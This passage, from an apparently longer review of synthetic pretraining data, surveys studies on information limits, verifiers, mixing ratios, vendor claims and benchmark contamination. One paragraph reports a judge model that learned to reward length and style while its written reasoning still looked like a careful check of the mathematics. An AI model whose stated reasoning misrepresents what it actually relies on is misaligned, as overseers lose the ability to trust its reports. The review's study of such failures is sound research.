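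GPT-4 answered only 51.3% of the questions correctly from memory, and the much smaller student beat it. The student must therefore have learned facts from the books beyond what GPT-4 already knew. GPT-4 may still have contributed a lot, because it answered 86% correctly when given the books, so its essays could pass on an understanding that the student would not have reached alone. The team had not yet tried having a model write its own training essays.

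The facts in this experiment came from human text, which developers are short of. Like repetition, EntiGraph helps a model learn more from each document, but it needs new documents to teach new facts.

### Conclusions that are already implied

The student learned more from EntiGraph's essays than from the books, even though the essays contain no facts that are missing from the books. Yang and colleagues explain this as a rearrangement of knowledge. If one chapter relates A to B and another relates B to C, a model that trains on the book may learn both relations without learning how A relates to C. A generator given the whole text can write out the relation between A and C.

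They describe the process with a simple model in which each entity has λ stated relations on average, and any chain of relations counts as a deduction. With many entities, the share of pairs that the synthetic text can eventually connect is about

(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ × (ρ − 1)).

This gives 34% for λ = 1.5 and 88% for λ = 3. The remaining pairs have no chain between them, so they stay unconnected however much text the generator writes. The estimate is too high because many real relations do not form chains. For example, if Ada sued Ben and Ben sued Cara, nothing follows about Ada and Cara.

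The data processing inequality doesn't count deductions as new information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power and so sees every consequence of a text at once. The number 8,051 determines its two prime factors, but most people would need a while to find 83 and 97. The rules of a board game are also short, and AlphaZero reached superhuman skill from them by playing against itself.

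Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. A rough way to measure it is to train a model on the data and add up how far its loss is above its final value at each step of training. Random characters score close to zero because there is nothing to learn, and so does repetitive text because the model learns it almost immediately. By this measure, computation alone can create information. The researchers stress that a high score does not guarantee that what the model learned is useful for a particular task.

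Computation can even improve a model's answers without any outside check. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts. If a developer trains it on its most common answer, it will soon be right almost every time. Zelikman and colleagues suggested this kind of majority voting for questions without known answers. But if 60% of the attempts at a question make the same mistake, the training will make the model wrong almost every time.

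Some evidence suggests that a model can benefit from its own text without a stronger teacher. In work that Yang presents, researchers trained a model to write one web document from a related one, had it write new documents, and trained another model on the original and new documents together. This gave about 40% of the improvement they got from 20 times as much real data. Yang attributes the gain to connections between documents, which ordinary pretraining hardly uses.

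### What a verifier adds

A verifier brings in new information whenever the model could not have predicted its verdict. Li and colleagues add a term for this to the inequality, with S for the verdicts:

I(X; Z at round t + 1) ≤ I(X; Z at round t) + I(X; S | Z at round t).

The last term is what the verdicts reveal about the task beyond what the model already knows.

Suppose that a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 16. An event with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of information, so an acceptance carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. This is the most that an accepted attempt can add, and it adds less if the verdict partly reflects luck or a flaw in the test. A rejection carries only log₂(16/15), or 0.09 bits, because the model was likely to fail anyway. The average verdict is worth

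(1/16) × 4 + (15/16) × 0.09 ≈ 0.34 bits.

A yes-or-no verdict on a model's answer gives the most information, one bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time, and none when it always succeeds or always fails. On harder problems, each acceptance carries more information, but each additional bit doubles the average number of attempts needed. At a success rate of one in a million, an acceptance carries about 20 bits.

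In CommonsenseQA, choosing one of five answers takes log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, so the answer key for all 9,741 training questions holds about 22,600 bits, or less than 3 kilobytes. Using that key, the questions and ten examples of reasoning, Zelikman and colleagues roughly doubled GPT-J's score. Training on the answers alone used the same key but scored 12.5 points lower, so the difference came from reasoning that GPT-J wrote itself. The model must have had most of the necessary knowledge already, and the verifier selected which of its own attempts to train it on.

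The method therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin improving this way even on addition. The method also has trouble when a model can succeed by guessing. With five choices, a guess is right a fifth of the time, however bad the reasoning given for it. When the researchers made sampling more random to collect more correct answers, more of these came with bad reasoning, and the trained models got worse.

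Li and colleagues argue that a few bits can achieve so much because all of them are relevant. If a problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, a model that learns to reproduce one of them has to learn 10 bits that only identify which one a person happened to write. A verifier accepts all 1,024, so the model learns only what makes a solution correct, and they expect that to carry over better to other tasks. Their argument is plausible, but they undervalue written solutions. In their calculation, a model that trains on a reference solution learns only whether its own attempt matched it word for word. In practice, the model trains on the whole solution, which may include a step it would never have found.

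A verdict also tells us only about what the verifier checks. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge solutions, using correct ones from one family of models and incorrect ones from another that wrote more tersely. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics, and the problem became visible only when its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving.

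### What each source could supply

| Source of information | Could supply | Could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger generator | Facts and methods that the generator already has | Knowledge beyond the generator's own, and so nothing new for the strongest model |
| Source documents | New facts, including recent or private ones | Facts that nobody has recorded |
| Computation | Deductions, worked calculations and links between known facts | Facts that do not follow from known ones, such as the result of an experiment |
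| A verifier | Reliable use of methods that the model sometimes finds and, over many rounds, solutions that no person has written | A start on problems that the model never solves, or skill at work that nobody can check |

Only computation and verifiers can keep adding information to synthetic text without more human text. They mostly supply skills, so a model that relied on them could become much better at proving theorems and still lack recent facts, such as who won last week's election.

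The theory cannot predict whether such skills carry over to other tasks, because it measures only information about an X fixed in advance. A verifier for the word problems about apples contains no information about which colleagues are free in the morning, so only experiments can show whether practice on those problems improves scheduling.

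## What synthetic text does in pretraining

Researchers have trained well over a thousand models partly or wholly on synthetic text, and most teams report an improvement, but they mean different things by it:

1. Faster learning: the model reaches a given loss or test score after fewer training tokens.
2. A better final model when text is plentiful: adding synthetic text helps even if the developer has as much web text as the model can use.
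3. A better final model when text is scarce: the model does better than one that reads the same limited text again.

Synthetic text helps with the data shortage only if training on it improves a model more than training again on the existing text. If it only helps the model learn faster, it mainly saves computation, which a developer who has run out of text still has. Most experiments compare synthetic text with fresh web text, so they cannot show whether it works better than repeating existing text.

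### Faster learning from mixed text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, by researchers at Meta and Virginia Tech, compares unfiltered web text with three kinds of synthetic text: textbook chapters, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and web pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedic English. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, then measured the models' loss on 15 collections of ordinary text.

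Models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than models trained on web text, and models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. But when the training set was large, a model trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as one trained on web text alone. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two thirds textbooks stayed behind it.

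This is mostly evidence of faster learning. The team also estimated the loss that each mixture would approach with unlimited data and parameters, and the estimate was lowest for the mixture with one third encyclopedic text. If that is right, synthetic text would improve the final model even when web text is plentiful. But the estimate extrapolates far beyond the models the team trained. The advantage of adding textbooks also seemed to shrink as models grew, with training fixed at 50 billion tokens.

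Unfiltered web text is also an easy baseline to beat. Rewriting messy pages in clear English brings some of the same benefit as filtering out low-quality pages, so developers who already filter their text should expect a smaller speed-up from rewriting.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared synthetic text with high-quality web text. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests, from general knowledge to arithmetic. Among the datasets of unaltered web text, DCLM, an open collection of filtered pages, scored best. Each synthetic mixture was half original web pages and half rewrites, which a model with 1 billion parameters produced from the highest-rated pages in another collection, FineWeb.

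| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM, no synthetic text | 13.8 |
| FineWeb's highest-rated pages, no synthetic text | 11.8 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.3 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-like passages of extracted knowledge | 11.8 |

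Most formats improved on the FineWeb pages they came from, but only some beat DCLM. A mix of DCLM and tutorials made from it scored 13.7, no better than DCLM alone. This fits an earlier result in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, where rephrasing helped less as the quality of the source text rose.

### Synthetic text when human text is scarce

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave their models only 5 to 15% of the human text that the compute-optimal rule calls for. They expect the next generation of leading models to have about 10%. Their method, SynPro, works in a cycle:

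1. A generator rewrites every document, both by rephrasing it and by turning it into another form, such as a question and answer.
2. The student trains on the original and synthetic documents until it stops improving.
3. The researchers retrain the generator by reinforcement learning. They reward text that is well written, faithful to the source and useful to the student in its current state.
4. The generator writes a new set of documents, and the student continues training on everything produced so far.

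The table gives average accuracy on nine tests, in per cent. The models in the last column were trained on as many tokens as the SynPro models, but all their tokens were fresh.

| Parameters | Human text available | Repetition | SynPro | Fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion tokens | 47.3 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
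| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

Yu and Xiong estimate that applying SynPro to the human text was worth 3.4 to 8.6 times as much fresh text as repeating it. If training sets keep growing at their historical rate, a gain of that size would postpone the shortage by 1.4 to 2.5 years.

SynPro beat fresh text in three of these comparisons, which is suspicious because rewording 4 billion tokens cannot supply the facts in 70 billion different ones. The generator may have added knowledge of its own, since it started as a finished 1-billion-parameter model trained on other text. But when Yu and Xiong stopped rewarding faithfulness, the average score in the first row fell from 50.3 to 48.5. If the generator's own knowledge were the main benefit, giving it more freedom should have raised the score.

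The tests themselves are a more likely explanation. The SynPro model with 2 billion parameters scored 5.6 points higher than the fresh-text model on the everyday-knowledge questions of CommonsenseQA, but 2.6 points lower on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. Training on questions and answers probably prepared it better for some tests than for others. The researchers also judged how useful text was to the student model on a collection of tasks with instructions, which may have favoured text that resembles a test.

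Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used a stronger baseline and measured loss on ordinary web text, where learning a question format does not improve the score. They reused the 200 million tokens from their earlier work on unlimited computation, with a model of 300 million parameters. They tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay for both the baseline and the synthetic data.

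With 32 rephrased versions of every document, the loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41. Matching that by repeating the human text would have required 1.48 times as much of it. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document, with the original at the end, raised that figure to 1.64. Splitting each original into pieces and having the generator explain how each piece led to the next raised it to 1.80. At the historical growth rate of training sets, these gains would postpone a shortage by about five to eight months.

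With the synthetic text, the model could also be trained on the original text up to 32 times before it overfitted, instead of 16. The gains added to those from ensembling, with rephrasing and long documents each lowering the estimated limit for an ensemble by at least 0.12.

EntiGraph also helps when text is scarce, but the experiment tested how well an already trained model knew particular books, so it is weak evidence about the general abilities a model gains from pretraining.

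### A generator without a stronger teacher

All these generators had been trained on much more text than the researchers gave the student. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from a family trained on about 15 trillion tokens, to help a student with only 200 million tokens. A company training the world's strongest model cannot get that kind of help. If the student benefits mainly from the generator's training data, synthetic text only passes on the value of human text that someone has already used.

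Kim and colleagues give two reasons to think their result is more than distillation. When they made the student five times larger and kept the same generator, the synthetic text helped more, although the larger student had less to gain from a teacher. They also cite earlier work in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got better at a factual task by training on text it had rephrased itself. Both results are encouraging, but the larger student was still much smaller than the generator and had been trained on far less text. Settling the question requires a generator trained on the same limited text as the student.

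*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that Yang presented, in which a generator learned to write one web page from a related one. The generator had 3 billion parameters, the same as the student, and learned only from the same fixed collection of web pages. Given a forum post listing good coffee houses in San Diego, it wrote an essay on espresso machines and beans.

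In the smaller experiment, each model trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline repeated 10 billion tokens of human text 20 times. A second model repeated the same text 12.5 times and added 75 billion synthetic tokens, and a third used 200 billion fresh tokens. Average accuracy on six sets of questions was 47.7% for the baseline, 50.0% with synthetic text and 53.2% with fresh text, so synthetic text gave 42% of the improvement that fresh text did.

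The larger experiment used 50 billion tokens of human text and a trillion tokens of training. Synthetic text gave 48% of the improvement from fresh text, though the fresh-text model had only 482 billion different tokens and had to read them about twice. The benefit looks much smaller when measured by how well the models predict text:

| Measure | Share of the fresh-text gain, 200 billion training tokens | Share of the fresh-text gain, 1 trillion training tokens |
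|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions | 42% | 48% |
| Perplexity on web text (OpenWebText2) | 52% | 17% |
| Perplexity on stories (LAMBADA) | 46% | 14% |

Even fresh text improved perplexity only slightly in the larger experiment, so these percentages are less certain. Still, they make it hard to claim that the method keeps nearly half the value of fresh text as training grows.

The baseline may also have been weak. It repeated the text twenty times, while repetition is nearly as good as fresh text only up to about four passes, and Yang and colleagues used the same training settings for every run. Some of the gain could come from replacing the least useful repeats. The final training runs used the same number of tokens, but training the generator and producing 75 or 125 billion tokens took more computation.

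Even with these reservations, this is the most relevant result for the shortage argument, because it shows that a model can learn more from a fixed collection of human text without help from a model trained on more text. The gain still depends on the human text, and nobody has shown that repeating the process several times would keep helping.

### How much synthetic text to mix in

The best share of synthetic text varies greatly between studies:

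| Study | Measure | Alternative to the synthetic text | Share of synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | Loss on ordinary text | Fresh, unfiltered web text | About 30% was best |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Scores on 12 tests | Fresh, filtered web text | 60 to 80% was best |
| Kim and colleagues | Loss on web text | More passes through the same text | 75 to 90% was best |
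| Yang and colleagues | Perplexity and test scores | More passes through the same text | 37.5% in the smaller run, 12.5% in the larger |

The 30% figure is imprecise because the researchers' detailed search tried shares of 20% and 50% but nothing in between. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% for small models and training sets to 30% for larger ones. For textbooks, the best share was less than 5% in small runs and grew with scale.

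Loss on ordinary text rises if a model is trained on too little of it, while training on many questions may raise a model's score on a test made of questions. That probably explains much of the difference between 30% and 60 to 80%. A developer can also use a higher share of synthetic text when real text is scarce, because the synthetic text replaces pages already repeated many times in training. Yang and colleagues may have used lower shares because their generator was weaker. In the smaller run, automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the generator's pages, compared with 1.8% of real pages.

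Training on synthetic text alone usually works less well than mixing it with web pages. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.3, while models trained on tutorials mixed with web pages scored 14.3. The difference was much smaller for synthetic mathematics problems, which gave 15.2 alone and 15.3 when mixed.

### Where the gains level off

Kim and colleagues found that the benefit of simple rephrasing flattened at about 32 versions of the same document, while the benefit of their long documents still seemed to be growing.

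Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, looked for a limit in mathematics. They used models that had already finished pretraining, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on up to 7.4 million synthetic problems with answers, or 4.5 billion tokens. A generator extracted concepts from web pages and combined them into new problems. A strong mathematics model wrote the answers, which the team did not check. The error rate on MATH, a test with problems at five levels of difficulty, followed

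error = B / (D₀ + D^β) + E.

D is the number of synthetic tokens, D₀ represents what the model had already learned, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited synthetic data. B and β are fitted constants. The curves correctly predicted the results of the largest runs, in which the 3-billion-parameter model solved 60.0% of the problems and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.3%.

The paper's best-known claim is that gains level off at about 300 billion tokens, nearly 70 times as many as in the largest run. The fitted curves predict that after a trillion tokens the smaller model would score 83.1% and the larger one 82.6%. It is hard to see why a smaller model would end up better at mathematics, so the far end of the curves is probably unreliable. The formula also forces the curves to level off, because the error it predicts can never fall below E.

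One experiment on scarce text used only 2,000 web pages, with up to 150 questions generated from each. Results were still improving at 150 questions when the generator recombined concepts, while rewording existing questions had already stopped helping. Recombining ideas therefore seems to get more from a document than restating it, at least in mathematics. But a model with 72 billion parameters generated the answers, so this is distillation, and it does not show that the strongest model could improve in the same way.

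### Released models and vendors' claims

Companies began using synthetic text before most of these experiments were run, and Microsoft's Phi series is an early example. For Phi-4, released in 2024, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports Microsoft's position that synthetic text particularly improves reasoning in long training runs, where more web text adds little. Microsoft also acknowledged that such text is less grounded in facts and can make a model invent more. Microsoft's claim about reasoning is compatible with that paper's poor results for textbooks, since reasoning tests and loss on ordinary text measure different things.

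Nvidia used rephrasing partly to get enough text for long runs. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) explains that strict filters had improved test scores but discarded 90% of the data, too much for a developer who wants to train on 15 trillion tokens. Nvidia combined several filters and added rephrased text. Niklaus and colleagues, who put the rephrased text at 2 trillion tokens, found that the synthetic part scored 13.5, slightly below DCLM's 13.8. But their run used only 21 billion tokens, too few to test whether the extra text helps once a developer has used up the best pages.

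Synthetic text is now common in the training data of open models. Kim and colleagues list Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, among recent releases that use it to improve quality or make up for limited data. This suggests that developers find synthetic text worthwhile, but they rarely train an otherwise identical model without it, so a released model's test scores don't measure how much the synthetic text contributed.

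*It's All Training* (2026) compares three otherwise identical models, each with 600 million parameters, trained on different text. One was trained entirely on SYNTH, a synthetic collection. The other two were trained on human text, one on about 17 passes through Wikipedia and the other on a little more than one pass through a set of educational documents. Neither human-text model could produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so both were given some extra training on conversations and test questions. The SYNTH model still scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

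Niklaus and colleagues found almost the opposite. SYNTH scored 10.0, the lowest of the four synthetic collections they compared and well below DCLM. They gave each model three examples and tested it without further training. In the other study, the SYNTH model's pretraining included instruction-following throughout, while the models trained on human text had only brief instruction training, which added about 0.2% to their training computation and contained no written reasoning. SYNTH is probably a quick way to make a small model useful, but that comparison does not show that it is better than web text in general.

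Datology AI, which sells data preparation, makes some of the strongest claims. It reports that models learn up to 7.7 times as fast from its synthetic collection, BeyondWeb, as from open web data. It also reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb scored 5.1 points higher than one trained on Cosmopedia, Hugging Face's synthetic collection, and 2.6 points higher than one trained on Nvidia's. But Cosmopedia is a weak baseline, since it scored only 10.3 in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, 3.4 points below DCLM.

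Niklaus and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent check, testing two BeyondWeb prompts that ask a generator to continue documents or summarise them. The resulting mixtures scored 13.7 and 13.0, so both improved on the FineWeb source pages but neither beat DCLM. This does not refute Datology AI's claim, since the company combines several methods. *BeyondWeb* (2025), its paper on the collection, argues that such variety becomes critical in training runs of trillions of tokens. Until someone outside the company tests the whole collection, the evidence that it speeds up learning remains the vendor's own.

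### Which abilities improve

Rephrased text helps most with answering questions and finding information in a passage. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points over DCLM. Lists of frequently asked questions raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, by 7.9 points. Every synthetic format scored lower than DCLM on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Tables, for example, scored 7.7 on HellaSwag, compared with 9.3 for DCLM.

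The losses probably come from what rewriting removes. A table or a list of questions states facts clearly, but it leaves out the loosely written stories and descriptions from which a model learns what usually happens next in everyday events. Some of the gains may come from practice with the test format. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking training data that matches the tests well for data that is better in general.

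Yu and Xiong separated the effects of two kinds of rewriting. Without rephrased documents, their model's HellaSwag score fell from 38.7% to 35.2%, the same score as with plain repetition. Without questions and other new formats, its score on the harder ARC questions fell from 32.8% to 28.1%. Rephrasing therefore seems to help the model with the flow of language, while reformatting seems to help it use facts. As training continued, the generator also learned to write more factual questions, increasing their share from 45% to 54%. This suggests that the student still lacked facts most.

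Whether synthetic text improves factual recall or reasoning depends largely on its source. Text generated from documents can reinforce the facts in those documents, as with EntiGraph. Textbooks written mainly from the generator's memory may show the steps of an argument well, but they repeat the generator's factual mistakes. Microsoft's account of Phi-4 fits this pattern, with better reasoning and weaker factual recall.

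### Prompts, generators and source documents

Using a larger generator often doesn't improve the synthetic text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, text from a model with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a model with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion model's and was sometimes worse. Niklaus and colleagues found that the gains stopped at an even smaller size. For mathematics problems, the score was 13.8 with a generator of 270 million parameters, 15.3 with 1 billion and 14.8 with 27 billion. The pattern was similar for students (the models trained on the text) with up to 6.2 billion parameters. However, one complicated prompt, which asked the generator to plan before rewriting, required a generator with 4 billion parameters.

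In a study by Niklaus and colleagues, SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, was the best generator of training text, and models trained on its text learned more than those trained on Qwen3's. Its output was also among the untidiest. When writing mathematics problems, it gave a complete solution in only 68% of the outputs they examined, while Qwen3 followed the instructions perfectly. But Qwen3's texts were more repetitive: 115 out of 1,000 began with the same introduction, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than a consistent format. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, which may have helped.

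Generating synthetic text takes little compute if small generators are good enough. A model with 1.7 billion parameters needs about 3.4 billion operations to write a token, and training a model with 100 billion parameters on that token takes about 600 billion. Even if the generator also has to read a source document of the same length, generating the text adds only about 1% to the compute needed for training. Epoch AI estimated that synthetic data would double the total, but it assumed a much more capable generator. Nobody has published a comparable test that trains a model with 100 billion parameters, so a leading model might still need better text than a small generator can write.

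Small generators could also help developers use pages they now throw away. Niklaus and colleagues took FineWeb's lowest-rated pages, rewrote them as tutorials and mixed them with an equal amount of the highest-rated pages. Training on the mixture gave a score of 13.0, compared with 11.8 for the highest-rated pages alone and 8.8 for the lowest-rated pages unrewritten. If rewriting worked on all the web text that the 2028 forecast treats as too poor for training, the usable stock would grow about fivefold and the shortage would come a little under two years later. The real gain would be smaller, because much of the rejected text is duplicated or contains nothing worth rewriting.

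## Whether benchmark gains from synthetic data survive fresh tests

Much of the evidence for synthetic data consists of higher scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Synthetic data can raise these scores without giving the model the ability they are meant to measure. Many benchmarks are on the web, so the model that generates the data has often been trained on them and may reproduce their questions in other words. Researchers call it contamination when training data contain test questions or close copies of them. Developers may also write their prompts with a benchmark in mind, and the model trained on the resulting data then learns the benchmark's format.

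### A copy that a word filter misses

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words from the test. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how easily a copy can escape. One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021:

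| Test question | Reworded copy |
|---|---|
| "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." | "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day." |
| "She eats three for breakfast every morning" | "She consumes three of them for her morning meal" |
| "bakes muffins for her friends every day with four" | "uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily" |

In both versions Janet sells the remaining eggs for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × $2 = $18 a day. The two texts never share more than four words in a row, so a filter that checks for ten shared words in a row finds no match.

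The team had a language model reword whole benchmarks in this way and trained other models on the result. This raised the GSM8K score of Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta, from 28.7% to 95.3%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's 67.0%. These are extreme cases, because the models trained on a reworded copy of every test question. They show how much contamination can distort a score, but not how common it is.

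The same paper also found contamination that seems unintentional. CodeAlpaca, a collection of 20,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 21 HumanEval problems. One is to add the numbers from 1 to n, an exercise that almost any generator of programming lessons will eventually produce.

An audit based on matching words is therefore only weak reassurance. Niklaus and colleagues searched their synthetic text for ten-word overlaps with their tests and flagged at most 0.057% of documents. This makes extensive verbatim copying unlikely, but the search could not detect rewordings. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that distilled examples and fragments of solutions can point to an answer just as rewordings can.

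In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded or equivalent versions of benchmark problems. The search covered all the data used after pretraining and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. A program picked out the most similar texts, and a language model judged whether solving one problem would be enough to solve the other. They found equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. All the usual filters together removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

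The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any good programming course covers. A model that learned this from a course has learned to program, though its score is still weak evidence of how well it would solve unfamiliar problems.

### New school problems

A more direct check is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. The team checked the answers, matched their magnitudes to those in GSM8K, and kept 1,205 problems.

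The table shows how many percentage points models lost on the new problems. A negative number means they did better on them. The averages are calculated from the paper's full results. The alternative prompt used worked examples from outside GSM8K.

| Models | Range, standard prompt | Average, standard prompt | Average, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi (6 models) | 1.1 to 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
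| Llama 3 (4) | 1.1 to 6.2 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral (10) | −0.1 to 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (4) | −1.2 to 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Claude (4) | −2.2 to 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemini (4) | −3.8 to 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.9 |

Microsoft's Phi models, which rely heavily on synthetic text, lost the most on average under both prompts. This fits the suspicion that synthetic data inflates scores, but it doesn't establish the cause. Meta didn't build Llama 3 around synthetic text, yet its 8-billion-parameter models lost about as much as the worst Phi models under the standard prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how much synthetic text they use, so their models can't serve as a comparison group trained without it. A two-point loss for a single model could also be due to chance.

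The Phi models kept most of their accuracy on the new test. Even Phi-2, which lost the most, kept about nine tenths of its score, falling from 56.6% to 50.4%. Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters, solved 54.4% of the new problems. Phi-2 could not have come so close to that if it had mainly memorised GSM8K.

The strongest models' scores barely fell. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score did not fall, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that model. A model that can solve 92% of the problems unaided can gain at most 8 points by memorising answers, so a small drop does not prove that its training data were clean.

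The new problems do not seem to have been harder than the old ones, and may have been slightly easier. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, and they could hardly tell the two sets apart. The team also tested GPT-2, which is older than GSM8K, but it solved under 1% of either set, too few to tell much about their relative difficulty.

Contamination probably explains only part of the losses. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, the old test, tended to lose more, but the correlation was only 0.36. A Mistral-based mathematics model had one of the largest losses, 7.2 points, even though it assigned the test a fairly low probability. Its training included a reward model built with synthetic data, and the researchers suspect that this passed on the reasoning behind GSM8K's answers but not the questions. Developers can also overfit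 to a benchmark by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

### Tests newer than the training data

A test can also be fresh because it didn't exist when the developer collected the training data. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, tested phi-4 on the American school mathematics contests of November 2024. Microsoft had finished collecting the model's training data, most of it synthetic, before the contests, and the team chose all its training settings before running the test. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored higher than much larger models from other companies.

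This is better evidence than a high score on an old benchmark, and it makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for phi-4's skill at contest mathematics. But the model's developer reported the result, and new contest problems resemble those of earlier years. Of the four levels of generalisation, the result mainly supports generalisation to natural items of the same task. It also can't be credited to synthetic data alone, since Microsoft had collected tens of millions of problems and solutions written by people. Abdin and colleagues found that human questions were substantially more effective for training than synthetic ones.

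Their other results show how much the choice of test matters. GPT-4o was phi-4's teacher, and Qwen 2.5 14B is about the same size as phi-4:

| Test | phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| LiveBench, a broad test with regularly updated questions | 47.6 | 46.6 | 57.6 |
| PhiBench, original questions written by Microsoft | 56.2 | 49.8 | 72.4 |

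Phi-4 beat its teacher on mathematics and science questions but scored 10 points lower on LiveBench and 16 points lower on PhiBench. It fell behind on PhiBench even though Microsoft used that test to guide its development, which should have favoured phi-4. This is probably because phi-4's gains are uneven. PhiBench includes debugging and finding errors in proofs, and Microsoft acknowledges that phi-4 is poor at following detailed instructions because its synthetic data concentrated on questions and reasoning.

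### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Writing new problems is expensive, so many researchers alter old ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates so that researchers could change the names and numbers. A model that has memorised an answer gets the altered problem wrong, but one that has learned the method should do just as well as before.

In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) ran this test on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller recent models, using 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points lower on the altered problems, so memorised answers explain very little of its skill at school mathematics.

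Irrelevant information lowers scores more. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the largest falls on GSM-Symbolic's problems exceed 60%, but it doesn't separate the effect of added clauses from that of changed numbers. According to *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), an earlier study in Bangla found that distracting details lowered ordinary models' scores by up to 41 points and reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20. Those models had only 3 to 12 billion parameters, and their small size, combined with the shortage of Bangla training text, may explain much of the drop.

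An added clause also makes a problem longer and puts another number in it. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separated these effects. It added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't to some problems, and a purely descriptive clause containing the same number to others. The misleading clause lowered accuracy by roughly 10 points and the descriptive one by 5 to 7, while descriptive text without a number had no measurable effect. The models' main difficulty was therefore the extra number, which they seem to have used as if every number in a problem mattered.

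The objection about difficulty also applies more strongly to altered problems than to GSM1k. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) warns that many ways of altering a problem can make its meaning ambiguous. If a problem describes a shop's apples as "smaller than usual", a careful reader may wonder whether to count them. A wrong answer is then due as much to the unclear question as to the model.

### Gains that stay within one benchmark

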